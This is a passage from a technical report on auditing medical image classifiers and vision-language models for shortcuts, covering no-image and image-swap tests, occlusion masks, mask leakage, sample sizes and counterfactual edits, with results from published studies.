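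The pass mark should also be hard to reach by moving a threshold. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that report findings even after researchers have erased them from the image. The team compared twelve pre-registered ways of improving a model and 270 rules for turning its scores into decisions. The apparent gains over the paper's main training method came from moving the threshold at which the model answered or abstained, rather than from better discrimination between images. A model that answers "no" more often will report fewer erased findings but miss more real ones. Anyone who chooses the pass mark after trying 270 rules will probably find a rule that passes by luck.

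The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. If a model fails in a share *p* of all patients, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this *rule of three*, an auditor who finds no failures in *n* cases can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 cases with no failures.

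The 300 cases are needed for each finding, because a model that handles pneumonia well may rely on the drain to detect collapsed lungs. Thirteen findings would require 3,900 cases. In one part of their audit, Lotfinia and colleagues had 50 X-rays with each of thirteen findings and 50 without it. A flawless result on 50 would only show that the failure rate was below about 6%, so a study of this size can reveal a common fault but can't show that a fault is rare.

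The rule also assumes independent cases drawn from the patients the model will serve, so it doesn't hold for repeated X-rays of one patient or for hand-picked textbook examples. It is also strict. A model that fails in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure, even though its failure rate is below 1%. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs roughly 470 cases to show a rate below 1%. It may be wiser to plan a larger sample and allow a few failures, as long as the auditor fixes the number allowed in advance.

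### What metadata or a single cue can predict

A metadata baseline is a simple statistical model that predicts disease from what the hospital recorded about a patient, such as age, sex and ward, without using the image. If the baseline does nearly as well as the image model, the image model's score is poor evidence that it detects disease. In a study that pools several hospitals, a baseline given only the hospital's name may do well.

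The glaucoma study is a good candidate for such a baseline. None of the patients under 20 had glaucoma, while 82% of the images from people aged 80 or over came from glaucoma patients. Earlier research had found that retinal photographs contain a lot of information about age. Hemelings and colleagues thought their networks used age only to a limited degree, because performance was higher than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. But an AUC and a correlation are on different scales. Based on their table of glaucoma by age group, ranking the images by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. This is a rough baseline, since the table counts images while the study scored patients, but it is a fairer comparison than 0.5 for the AUC of 0.87 without the disc. The retina outside the disc probably does show glaucoma, but by a smaller margin than the 0.87 suggests. Comparing patients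 of the same age would show whether it does.

A cue-only baseline tests one suspected shortcut. If the cue is an object, such as a label on an X-ray, the auditor can crop it out and train a network on the crops. Contrast and sharpness are harder to isolate because they affect the whole image, including the signs of disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, randomly split them in half and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only contrast, as there was no disease to find. The paper trained a second network to detect sharpness in the same way.

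Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and months. The first test used the original images to check that the detective doesn't respond to the disease, so it should be unable to tell positive from negative patients. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, and the matching detective separated the groups perfectly.

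On COVIDx, the certified detectives reached an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 on the three medically curated collections. The researchers also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers. One trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. One trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections. The two training sets surely differed in other ways too, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop. A detective finds only the cue it was trained for, so a clean result doesn't rule out other cues. But the test needs few resources and, unlike most other audit methods, works before anyone has trained the diagnostic model.

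### Leaving out the image

With a vision-language model, the auditor also needs to know the *question prior*, the answer the model would give from the question's wording alone. The auditor can estimate it by removing or replacing the image, but the several ways of doing this test slightly different things.

| What the model receives with the question | What it can still use | What complicates the result |
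|---|---|---|
| No image | Wording and answer options | The model may refuse, or describe an imaginary image |
| A blank or noise image | Wording, and the fact that there is an image | The model may have a default answer for strange images |
| The image cut into patches and shuffled | Wording, texture, brightness, traces of the scanner | Some diseases remain visible as texture |
| Another patient's image with the same correct answer | A real image | The new case may be harder |
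| Another patient's image with the opposite correct answer | A real image | An unchanged answer may mean that the model misread the new image |

Asadi and colleagues tested models with the images missing but left the prompts unchanged, including the instructions to consult the image. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones tended to be at the upper end. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures are now better evidence about the benchmarks than about current products.

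These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, random guessing scores 20%. GPT-5.1 scored about 44% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy without them. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers that share to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% and 68.8%, and the same correction lowers its share from 47% to 25%. An auditor should report the score above chance, especially for yes-or-no questions, where random guessing scores 50%.

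The text-only model that beat radiologists was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that Asadi and colleagues had trained further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large public benchmark of chest X-ray questions. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. It also wrote explanations that sometimes looked just like the official ones, so a fluent description of an image does not prove that the model received an image.

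The team also tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts. One asked the usual question as if an image were attached, and the other said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, the usual prompt gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and lower accuracy in five. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model responding as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly separates answers based on an imagined image from answers based directly on textual biases. The evidence for two modes is thin, since the comparison covered one model and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason. The case for running both versions is stronger, because auditors who tell the model that the image is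 missing may underestimate the question prior.

The silent version also reveals that a failed upload in a hospital could lead to an invented diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about non-existent images, in 20 categories. On average, the models confidently described details more than 60% of the time, and a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this to 90–100% for most of them. When asked repeatedly to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack.

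### What a no-image score shows

A high no-image score shows that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered without the image, so a good score on the benchmark can't prove that a model used the image. But a high no-image score doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, demonstrated the difference with text. In their main task, a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only one of the sentences was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both.

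The researchers then chose examples that a simpler model had answered correctly, mostly from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer. The full model usually gave the new one. Its accuracy was 75% to 90% for most types of change, but only 42% for one. A larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full models do sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. The no-image score is a reason to investigate a model, but the auditor has to change the image to find out what the model does.

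Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, apply the idea to single questions. Without showing the model the image, they measure the log probability that it gives the right answer to the question, and subtract the log probability that it gives the same answer to a neutral question, "What is the answer?" A high score means that the wording helps. For MedGemma on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, this score predicted which questions the model would answer correctly and confidently with the image, with an AUC of 0.677. The wording evidently mattered, but it was only a part of the explanation. They also object to counting every answer that stays the same without the image as a failure, because the prior and the image may both support the correct answer.

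Even carefully selected questions can contain clues that let a model answer without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% expected by chance. Its score fell to exactly 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which showed that the clue had been in the combination of options. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a hospital would want. Auditors should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

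Benchmarks can be designed so that questions are harder to answer without the image. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain MRI scans, removed or rebalanced predictable questions. A text-only baseline scored 44.6% on it, about 5 points above chance, compared with 27 points above chance on an older set of 3D scans. On the multiple-choice part of *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), models without images fell to the 25% expected from guessing. A model has to use the image to score well on such a benchmark, but it could still be using a drain or a scanner trace.

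Asadi and colleagues instead propose cleaning existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models in two. Much of the loss would have happened even with random guessing, because if three models guess among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions. The method also keeps the questions that the models got wrong without the image, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy set, below chance. The researchers say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

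### Swapping the image

Swapping in another patient's image tests the model itself. Lotfinia and colleagues asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray once with one that had the same correct answer and once with one that had the opposite answer. If a model uses the image, its answers should change much more often after the opposite-answer swap. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers after that swap and 18–26% after the same-answer swap. Mistral Small 4 changed 15% after the opposite-answer swap and 14% after the same-answer swap, so its changes did not follow the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

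Ordinary accuracy hid these differences. On the 452 MS-CXR cases, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma 4 26B, which did use the image. Every finding was present in these cases, so a program that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. A no-image test alone would also have been confusing, because two of the four systems that used the image responded differently without it: Gemma 4 refused to answer, while Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers.

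A swap can't show which part of the image affected the answer, because it replaces the lungs together with the drain, the markers and the scanner's traces. The invented drain detector from the start of this report would therefore do well on this test. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model made no use of the new image, since it may have used the image and still been wrong.

The result depends heavily on the choice of replacement image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with similar-looking ones that had a different recorded answer. These swaps lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48–61 points on general ones. This suggests that the models barely used the medical images, but the new image's recorded answer could belong to a different question, in which case the original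 answer might still be correct. Some of the training pairs that the team built in the same way had a similarity score of 1.00, the maximum. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided the problem by matching on the finding in the question.

Zafar and colleagues also compared several replacements for the image on 400 medical questions. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, scored 56.5% with the real image, 43.5% with a blank one and 34.5% with none. A version further trained on medical images scored 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8% in the same three conditions. The two models seem about equally dependent on the image when it is replaced with a blank one, but the second seems to depend on it very little when it is removed. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the test chosen.

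The team then trained its own model, CORAL, with a reward for changing its answer when the image changed. Accuracy rose to 63.3%, and the share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. However, accuracy without an image rose even more, from 34.5% to 50.8%, and CORAL gave the same answer to real and shuffled images more often than the original model did. Its training data also overlapped with the benchmarks. So although the reward reduced one kind of error, it's doubtful that the model came to depend more on the image overall.

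### When the text and the image disagree

In a clinic, a model may receive notes from the patient's file as well as a question. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped the text for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they kept the text and swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 still gave its original answer 82% of the time. It scored 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. Telling the models to prioritize the image made little difference.

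The data may exaggerate the problem. Software extracted the correct labels from radiologists' reports, and the paper describes the text given with each image sometimes as a report and sometimes as clinical history. If that text included the radiologist's conclusions, it practically contained the answer, and a human reader might have trusted it too. The experiment clearly shows which source GPT-5 follows when the text and image conflict, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 can't read an X-ray.

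In a second experiment, closer to everyday use, the researchers added up to five earlier reports, most of them about other body parts, such as the knee or the brain. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, while that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. Some models also changed their answers when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning. An audit of a VLM therefore has to specify the notes and the wording along with the pass mark, because a different hospital's template could change the result.

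Images of rare anatomy can test whether a model relies on its prior or on the image, without altering either. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as hands with extra fingers, and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. GPT-5 answered 79.9% of the questions correctly on the typical images and 43.9% on the unusual ones. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%, so the unusual images were somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to explain the models' drop. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' scores by 4 to 14 points, but a large gap remained. The 100 unusual images are spread over 34 questions, so the set can reveal a strong prior but is too small to measure the failure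 rate for any one condition.

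## Occlusion: hiding the relevant region, or everything else

*Occlusion* means hiding part of an image and measuring how the model's answer changes. Unlike swapping the whole image, it can test the relevant region separately from its surroundings. It needs only a mask and a way to run the model, so a hospital can try it on a product before using that product on patients.

### The procedure

The auditor runs the model on the intact images, records every score, and then repeats the run on altered copies:

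1. Hide the relevant region in every image. Healthy patients have no lesion to cover, so the mask should follow anatomy that everyone has, such as the lungs. If only the diseased images had a mask, its presence would give away the answer.
2. Hide everything except the relevant region.
3. Widen the visible or hidden area by degrees and note the size at which the score changes.
4. Hide an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, to see how much the hiding itself disturbs the model.

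Hiding the region and hiding everything else can give four combinations of results, each with more than one explanation.

| Score with the region hidden | Score with only the region visible | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays high | The model depends on the region | The region also contains a shortcut |
| Stays high | Falls | The model depends on outside evidence | Signs of the disease extend beyond the mask |
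| Stays high | Stays high | Either part is enough | A scanner trace covers the whole image |
| Falls | Falls | The model needs both parts | Masked images are too unfamiliar |

The hypothetical drain detector shows why widening the mask helps. If the mask hid only the lungs, the part of the tube outside the chest would still be visible and the AUC would stay at 0.89. Once the mask covered the whole tube, the AUC would fall to 0.5, and the auditor could infer that the cue lies in the strip covered last. But a real sign of disease in that strip would produce the same drop in AUC, so someone still has to look at what is there.

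### Testing a finished model or training a new one

An auditor can run a finished model on masked images to test what that model uses, or train a new network on them to test what information the masked images still contain. Training forces the new network to use whatever is left. A network trained on X-rays without lungs may learn to use the position of the shoulders, which a network trained on whole X-rays might have ignored. A finished model can fail on masked images that still contain plenty of information, because it has never processed an image with a region missing.

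Bissoto and colleagues hid skin lesions, and Hemelings and colleagues hid the optic disc. Both groups trained new networks, so their results describe the data rather than an existing product. Retraining requires the developer's data, which a hospital that buys a product rarely has. It is more useful for checking a data set before anyone builds a product on it.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Mask of Truth*. They used X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and removed side views, unsuitable images and those without a reliable lung mask, leaving 93,203. Software with an automatic quality check produced the masks. The networks had to detect five findings: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, a collapsed lung, atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air) and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

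The researchers made five versions of the data:

- the intact X-rays
- X-rays with the lungs cut out along their outline
- X-rays with a box covering the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the contents of the box

The box hides the shape of the lungs and also covers the heart, which stays visible when only the lungs are cut out. The team trained a network on each of the five versions and tested every network on all five.

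When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the lungs boxed out. The lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia with the lungs boxed out. A baseline that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The area around the box therefore contains more information than those three facts, but it could still be information about the patient or the hospital, such as how ill the patient was when the X-ray was taken.

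These figures describe the data. To find out what an ordinary network uses, the researchers used the masked X-rays to test the networks trained on intact ones. For all five findings, these networks did better with the lungs cut out than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, cut along the outline, they scored close to or below 0.5 for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. Their scores were considerably higher when the whole box was visible.

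Widening the masks gave similar results. The visible area had to grow well beyond the lungs before the scores came close to those on intact X-rays. When the researchers enlarged the hidden area instead, the scores for most findings had their steepest drop only after most of the image was hidden. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the image was completely black.

The network reads chest X-rays better with the lungs cut out than with only the lungs visible, but partly for reasons other than reliance on irrelevant evidence. An enlarged heart is still visible when the lungs are gone, and effusion collects in the space around the lungs, which a tight outline may leave uncovered. An image of only the lungs on a black background also differs more from a normal X-ray than one with the lungs cut out. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal features for masked and intact X-rays,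 using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.90 with the lungs cut out and 0.76 with only the lungs visible. They warn against reading much into these numbers, because images that share more pixels will naturally be more alike. This difference in shared pixels is also a reason to doubt the comparison between the two AUCs. The pneumonia result is harder to explain in these ways, since pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself and the score held up until almost nothing was visible.

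The team also checked whether a person could find the disease in what was left. A radiology resident with five years' experience examined 75 X-rays, three for each combination of finding and version. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, and the resident identified 2. Both were in images with the lungs cut out along the outline, and one was an enlarged heart. Obvious signs are therefore unlikely to have remained visible after masking, but subtle ones may have. The resident also had difficulty with intact X-rays, partly because nobody had told him the direction of the beam.

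Finally, the researchers tested the networks on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the American collection. Networks trained on intact X-rays had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.51 to 0.63 for those trained without the lungs and 0.51 to 0.67 for those trained on the lungs or the box alone. Cues from outside the lungs evidently transferred badly, as one would expect of shortcuts, but networks trained on the lungs or the box alone also did poorly. Because all the test images were intact, the test can't separate the effect of moving to a new hospital from the effect of switching from masked to intact X-rays.

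The researchers trained all these networks for the study, so no patient depended on them. The results show a problem with PadChest and ordinary networks trained on it that a developer could have found before releasing a product.

### Glaucoma: the right place, possibly the wrong feature

The retinal photographs came from Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 images from three cameras, in which experts had outlined the optic disc. The results on these photographs looked reassuring. The table shows the AUC of networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

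| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed at or near chance, as one would hope if they use the disc. This doesn't contradict the finding by Hemelings and colleagues that the rest of the retina shows glaucoma, because Chákṣu is a small collection, and a network that reaches only 0.68 on intact photographs may have had too few examples to learn fainter signs.

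The researchers then tested whether disc size alone could change the networks' predictions. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, the hollow at its centre, because glaucoma enlarges the cup. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. The researchers enlarged the masks for either the healthy photographs or those with glaucoma, and left the other group unchanged. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network trained without the disc also scored better as the holes in the glaucoma photographs grew, up to a point.

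Both networks were trained on photographs in which the edge of the mask shows how large the disc is, so the experiment doesn't prove that a network trained on intact photographs measures the disc in the same way. It does show that a model shouldn't pass an audit just because it uses the disc. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. Disc size also misleads doctors, who tend to miss glaucoma in small discs and wrongly suspect it in large ones.

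### Testing a written report one statement at a time

A vision-language model that writes a report makes many statements, and each can depend on a different part of the image. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing this dependence. It uses two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the findings, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, and adds a disease label to each box. An auditor can hide one finding, have the model write the report again and check which diagnoses changed.

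The benchmark separates two kinds of failure. Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and an effusion. If the auditor hides the effusion and the new report still mentions it, the model has taken a *direct shortcut*. If the auditor hides the heart and the new report no longer mentions the effusion, which is still visible, the model has taken a *contextual shortcut*. An ordinary occlusion test of one finding would miss the contextual kind because it never hides the neighbouring disease.

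Ruffini and colleagues tested eight vision-language models and found that the amount of shortcut behaviour varied considerably between models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on intact images were not necessarily those whose statements depended most on the relevant region, so a good score for report quality cannot replace an occlusion test.

Some of these cases may not be shortcuts. An enlarged heart can be legitimate evidence of fluid, so a model that still reports a hidden effusion may be making a sensible inference, or it may be repeating a common phrase. Hiding the heart as well would help to distinguish the two. It is harder to defend a model that misses a visible effusion.

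SHOVIR needs existing boxes, while CLEAR, the method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, also works on new reports. CLEAR splits a report into short phrases, blurs the image region that its grounding model proposes for each phrase, and asks the model under test the same question again. It records how closely any phrase in the second report matches the original phrase, and whether details such as a negation have changed. A second program scores how well the original phrase fits the image before and after blurring. A small statistical model uses these measurements to estimate the risk that the image doesn't support the phrase.

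CLEAR was tested on text from four vision-language models. The table gives CLEAR's AUC for telling unsupported phrases from supported ones, with the AUC of VASE, the strongest competing method overall, in brackets. VASE generates several answers and checks how consistent they are. The figures measure how well the two methods find errors, not how many errors each model makes.

| Model that wrote the text | MIMIC-CXR (reports) | IU-Xray (reports) | VQA-RAD (answers) | MIMIC-Diff-VQA (answers) |
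|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.80 (0.77) | 0.76 (0.76) | 0.77 (0.75) | 0.69 (0.67) |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.79 (0.74) | 0.76 (0.70) | 0.73 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.68) |
| Lingshu 7B | 0.75 (0.65) | 0.78 (0.74) | 0.72 (0.72) | 0.69 (0.63) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.68 (0.63) | 0.69 (0.68) | 0.77 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.65) |

CLEAR did better than VASE in 14 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes only slightly. At an AUC of 0.75, CLEAR ranks an unsupported phrase and a supported one in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That is good enough to choose phrases for a radiologist to check, but not to approve a report without a radiologist's review.

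Two language models produced the labels behind these scores by comparing each phrase with a reference report. The researchers kept only the phrases on which the models agreed, which probably removed some of the harder cases. They also built a cleaner set of 200 phrases, half correct and half with one wrong detail, such as "left" changed to "right", and had two clinicians check the labels. On this set, CLEAR's AUC was 0.80 for reports and 0.82 for answers.

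It's less clear how much of CLEAR's success comes from hiding the region. Its measurements of the text alone gave an average AUC of 0.71 on reports, and its measurements of the fit between image and phrase gave 0.65. Combining them gave 0.72, and rescaling them to make models and data sets comparable raised the AUC to 0.75. The text measurements include whether a phrase asserts or denies a finding, which doesn't depend on the blurring. If denials are more often wrong in a given model's reports, CLEAR could learn that without testing the image.

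Occlusion in general has trouble testing phrases that rule out an abnormality or report a normal finding. If a report mentions a fracture, hiding the fracture should make the mention disappear. If a report correctly rules out a fracture, hiding the bone gives the model no reason to report one, so the phrase will probably stay the same whether or not the model used the image. Such phrases made up 80% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87% of the errors it missed. They are common in reports, so the percentages alone don't prove that they are harder to test, but the logic of the test suggests that they are. An auditor can test them better by adding a disease to a healthy image than by hiding part of the image.

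### When the mask gives away the answer

A mask can hide every pixel of the lungs and still show their outline, which reveals the width of the heart and the height of the diaphragm. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how information in a mask's shape distorts the results when researchers train a new network on masked images. They studied a test of heatmaps in which researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks as important, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. The same mathematics applies to masks that follow anatomy.

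Let *C* be the diagnosis, *M* the mask and *x′* the masked image. *I*(*A*; *B*) is the *mutual information* between two things, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A vertical bar means "when this is already known". Then

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side is all the information the masked image contains about the diagnosis, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The auditor wants to know *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*), the part that comes from the remaining pixels. *I*(*C*; *M*) is the information in the shape of the mask alone. The last term, *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*), is what the mask would add for someone who already had the masked image. If the hole is plainly visible, the image already shows the mask, so this term is zero and all of *I*(*C*; *M*) counts towards the left side.

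In a simple example from Rong and colleagues, a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and the two are equally common. The auditor covers the object exactly with a black patch. The remaining pixels contain no information about the answer, but the position of the patch contains all of it, which is one bit. A retrained network can therefore be right every time without any pixels from the object. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same problem, in which the network learns a spurious correlation between the mask and the label.

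A box removes the outline but can still reveal size and position. In the glaucoma results, the AUC was 0.64 with the box and 0.78 with the disc cut along its outline, even though the box contains the whole disc and only a little more. The outline probably gave the network a precise measure of the disc, which may explain the difference. Using the same mask for every patient solves the problem completely, because a constant mask contains no information about anyone's diagnosis. Hemelings and colleagues could do this because a circle on the optic disc suits most eyes. Lungs vary more, and a mask large enough for all patients would cover most of the chest. If the masks must differ between patients, the auditor can train a network on the mask shapes alone to measure how much they reveal about the diagnosis.

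Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, instead makes the removed region hard to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise. It also avoids retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. ROAD works best for scattered pixels, because a whole lung filled in from its edges would be an obvious smooth patch. Even when the masks come from heatmaps, their shape evidently still affects ROAD's scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing heatmaps before using them as masks changed the scores in most comparisons, usually in the heatmap's favour, although smoothing can't add information about the model.

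### Signs beyond the mask and cues that replace each other

Signs of a disease can also extend past the mask, as with effusion, or the software may have drawn the mask badly. Widening the mask deals with both problems, and a reader like Sourget's resident can check whether anything recognisable is left. But a wider mask also covers nearby objects that the model may be using as shortcuts, so when the score falls, the auditor can't tell whether the mask has hidden the remaining signs of disease or a shortcut. If the auditor suspects a particular object, covering only that object is a better test.

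Hiding one cue may change nothing if another can replace it. For example, a model might report a collapsed lung if it detects either the collapse or a drain. In a patient with both, hiding either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an auditor who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The answer changes only when both are hidden. Sourget and colleagues found a possible example when a heatmap of an enlarged heart highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts but don't cause the enlargement.

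The remedy is to hide regions in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added region. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. SHAP, the heatmap method in Sourget's study, tests a sample of combinations, 1,000 per image in that study, and estimates each region's average contribution. How far such heatmaps can be trusted is a separate question. Sampling combinations does not help with a site signature that is present in every patch.

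### Images unlike any in training

Black rectangles aren't part of a patient's anatomy, so a model may respond to the rectangle rather than to the loss of what it covers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by blacking out random small squares in everyday photographs and testing ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. Its answers drifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, which resemble the pattern of squares more than the original photograph. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the network's new answers had little to do with what was still visible.

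The colour used to fill a masked region could make an irrelevant region look important. When Jain and co-authors deleted the regions that an explanation tool had ranked highest for ResNet-50, the model's prediction changed about as quickly as when they deleted random regions. They also ran the tool with eight different fill colours, and its top regions matched across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would have. An audit that uses only black masks might therefore be measuring the effect of the black fill rather than the importance of the region it hides.

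Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they receive the image as a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to hide. The network kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were gone, and when the answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. In a medical VLM, the auditor has to drop the patches before the encoder mixes their information, which requires access to the model's code. Buyers of commercial products seldom get that access. Convolutional networks became much more stable when Jain and colleagues retrained them with half the squares missing, but an auditor who retrains a model is testing a different one from the one on sale.

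With a closed product, the auditor can still compare several fills, such as black, the average grey, noise and blur. In CLEAR's comparison, the choice of fill barely mattered for MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, where the AUC stayed at 0.80. For LLaVA-Med on IU-Xray, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.78. These figures are averages over many phrases, so individual answers could still depend on the fill.

Masks at random locations show how much any mask changes a model's answers. If hiding the lungs changes 40% of the answers and hiding an equal area elsewhere changes 30%, the lungs matter much less than the 40% suggests. DeGrave and colleagues used 1,000 random patches for the same reason when they swapped side markers. The control is imperfect for large regions, because an X-ray has no second area the size of the lungs that is free of anatomy, markers or devices. None of these fills produces an image that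 could have come from a real patient, which is the reason to erase a finding realistically and compare the result with a matched control edit.

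## Counterfactual edits: changing one finding and leaving the rest

A *counterfactual edit* replaces a lesion with plausible healthy tissue, or adds a lesion to a healthy image, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If the edit works as intended, any change in the model's answer must come from the edited finding.

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this by erasing either the disease or the cue from the image and leaving the other in place. The table shows the outputs of three hypothetical models for a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a chest drain.

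| Edit | Model that uses only the lung | Drain detector | Model that needs either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse erased, drain kept | Healthy | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
| Drain erased, collapse kept | Collapsed lung | Healthy | Collapsed lung |

Erasing only the drain would not reveal the flaw in the third model, which would raise a false alarm for every patient who still has a drain after the lung has healed.

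### How a program edits an image

The simplest method is *inpainting*, in which the auditor marks an area and a program fills it in from its surroundings. TELEA, an algorithm from 2004, works inwards from the edge and leaves a smooth patch. LaMa, a neural network, can continue the texture of the tissue. Both can remove a small lesion but cannot add one on request.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can make counterfactual edits. One network edits images while a second learns to distinguish the edited images from real ones, and training them against each other makes the edits more realistic. DeGrave and colleagues used GANs to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used them to show people without medical training how an image would have to change for a classifier to change its answer. GANs tend to produce lower-resolution images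 and can be unstable to train, as Cooke, Jung and colleagues note in *RoentMod* (2025). Most newer tools use diffusion models instead.

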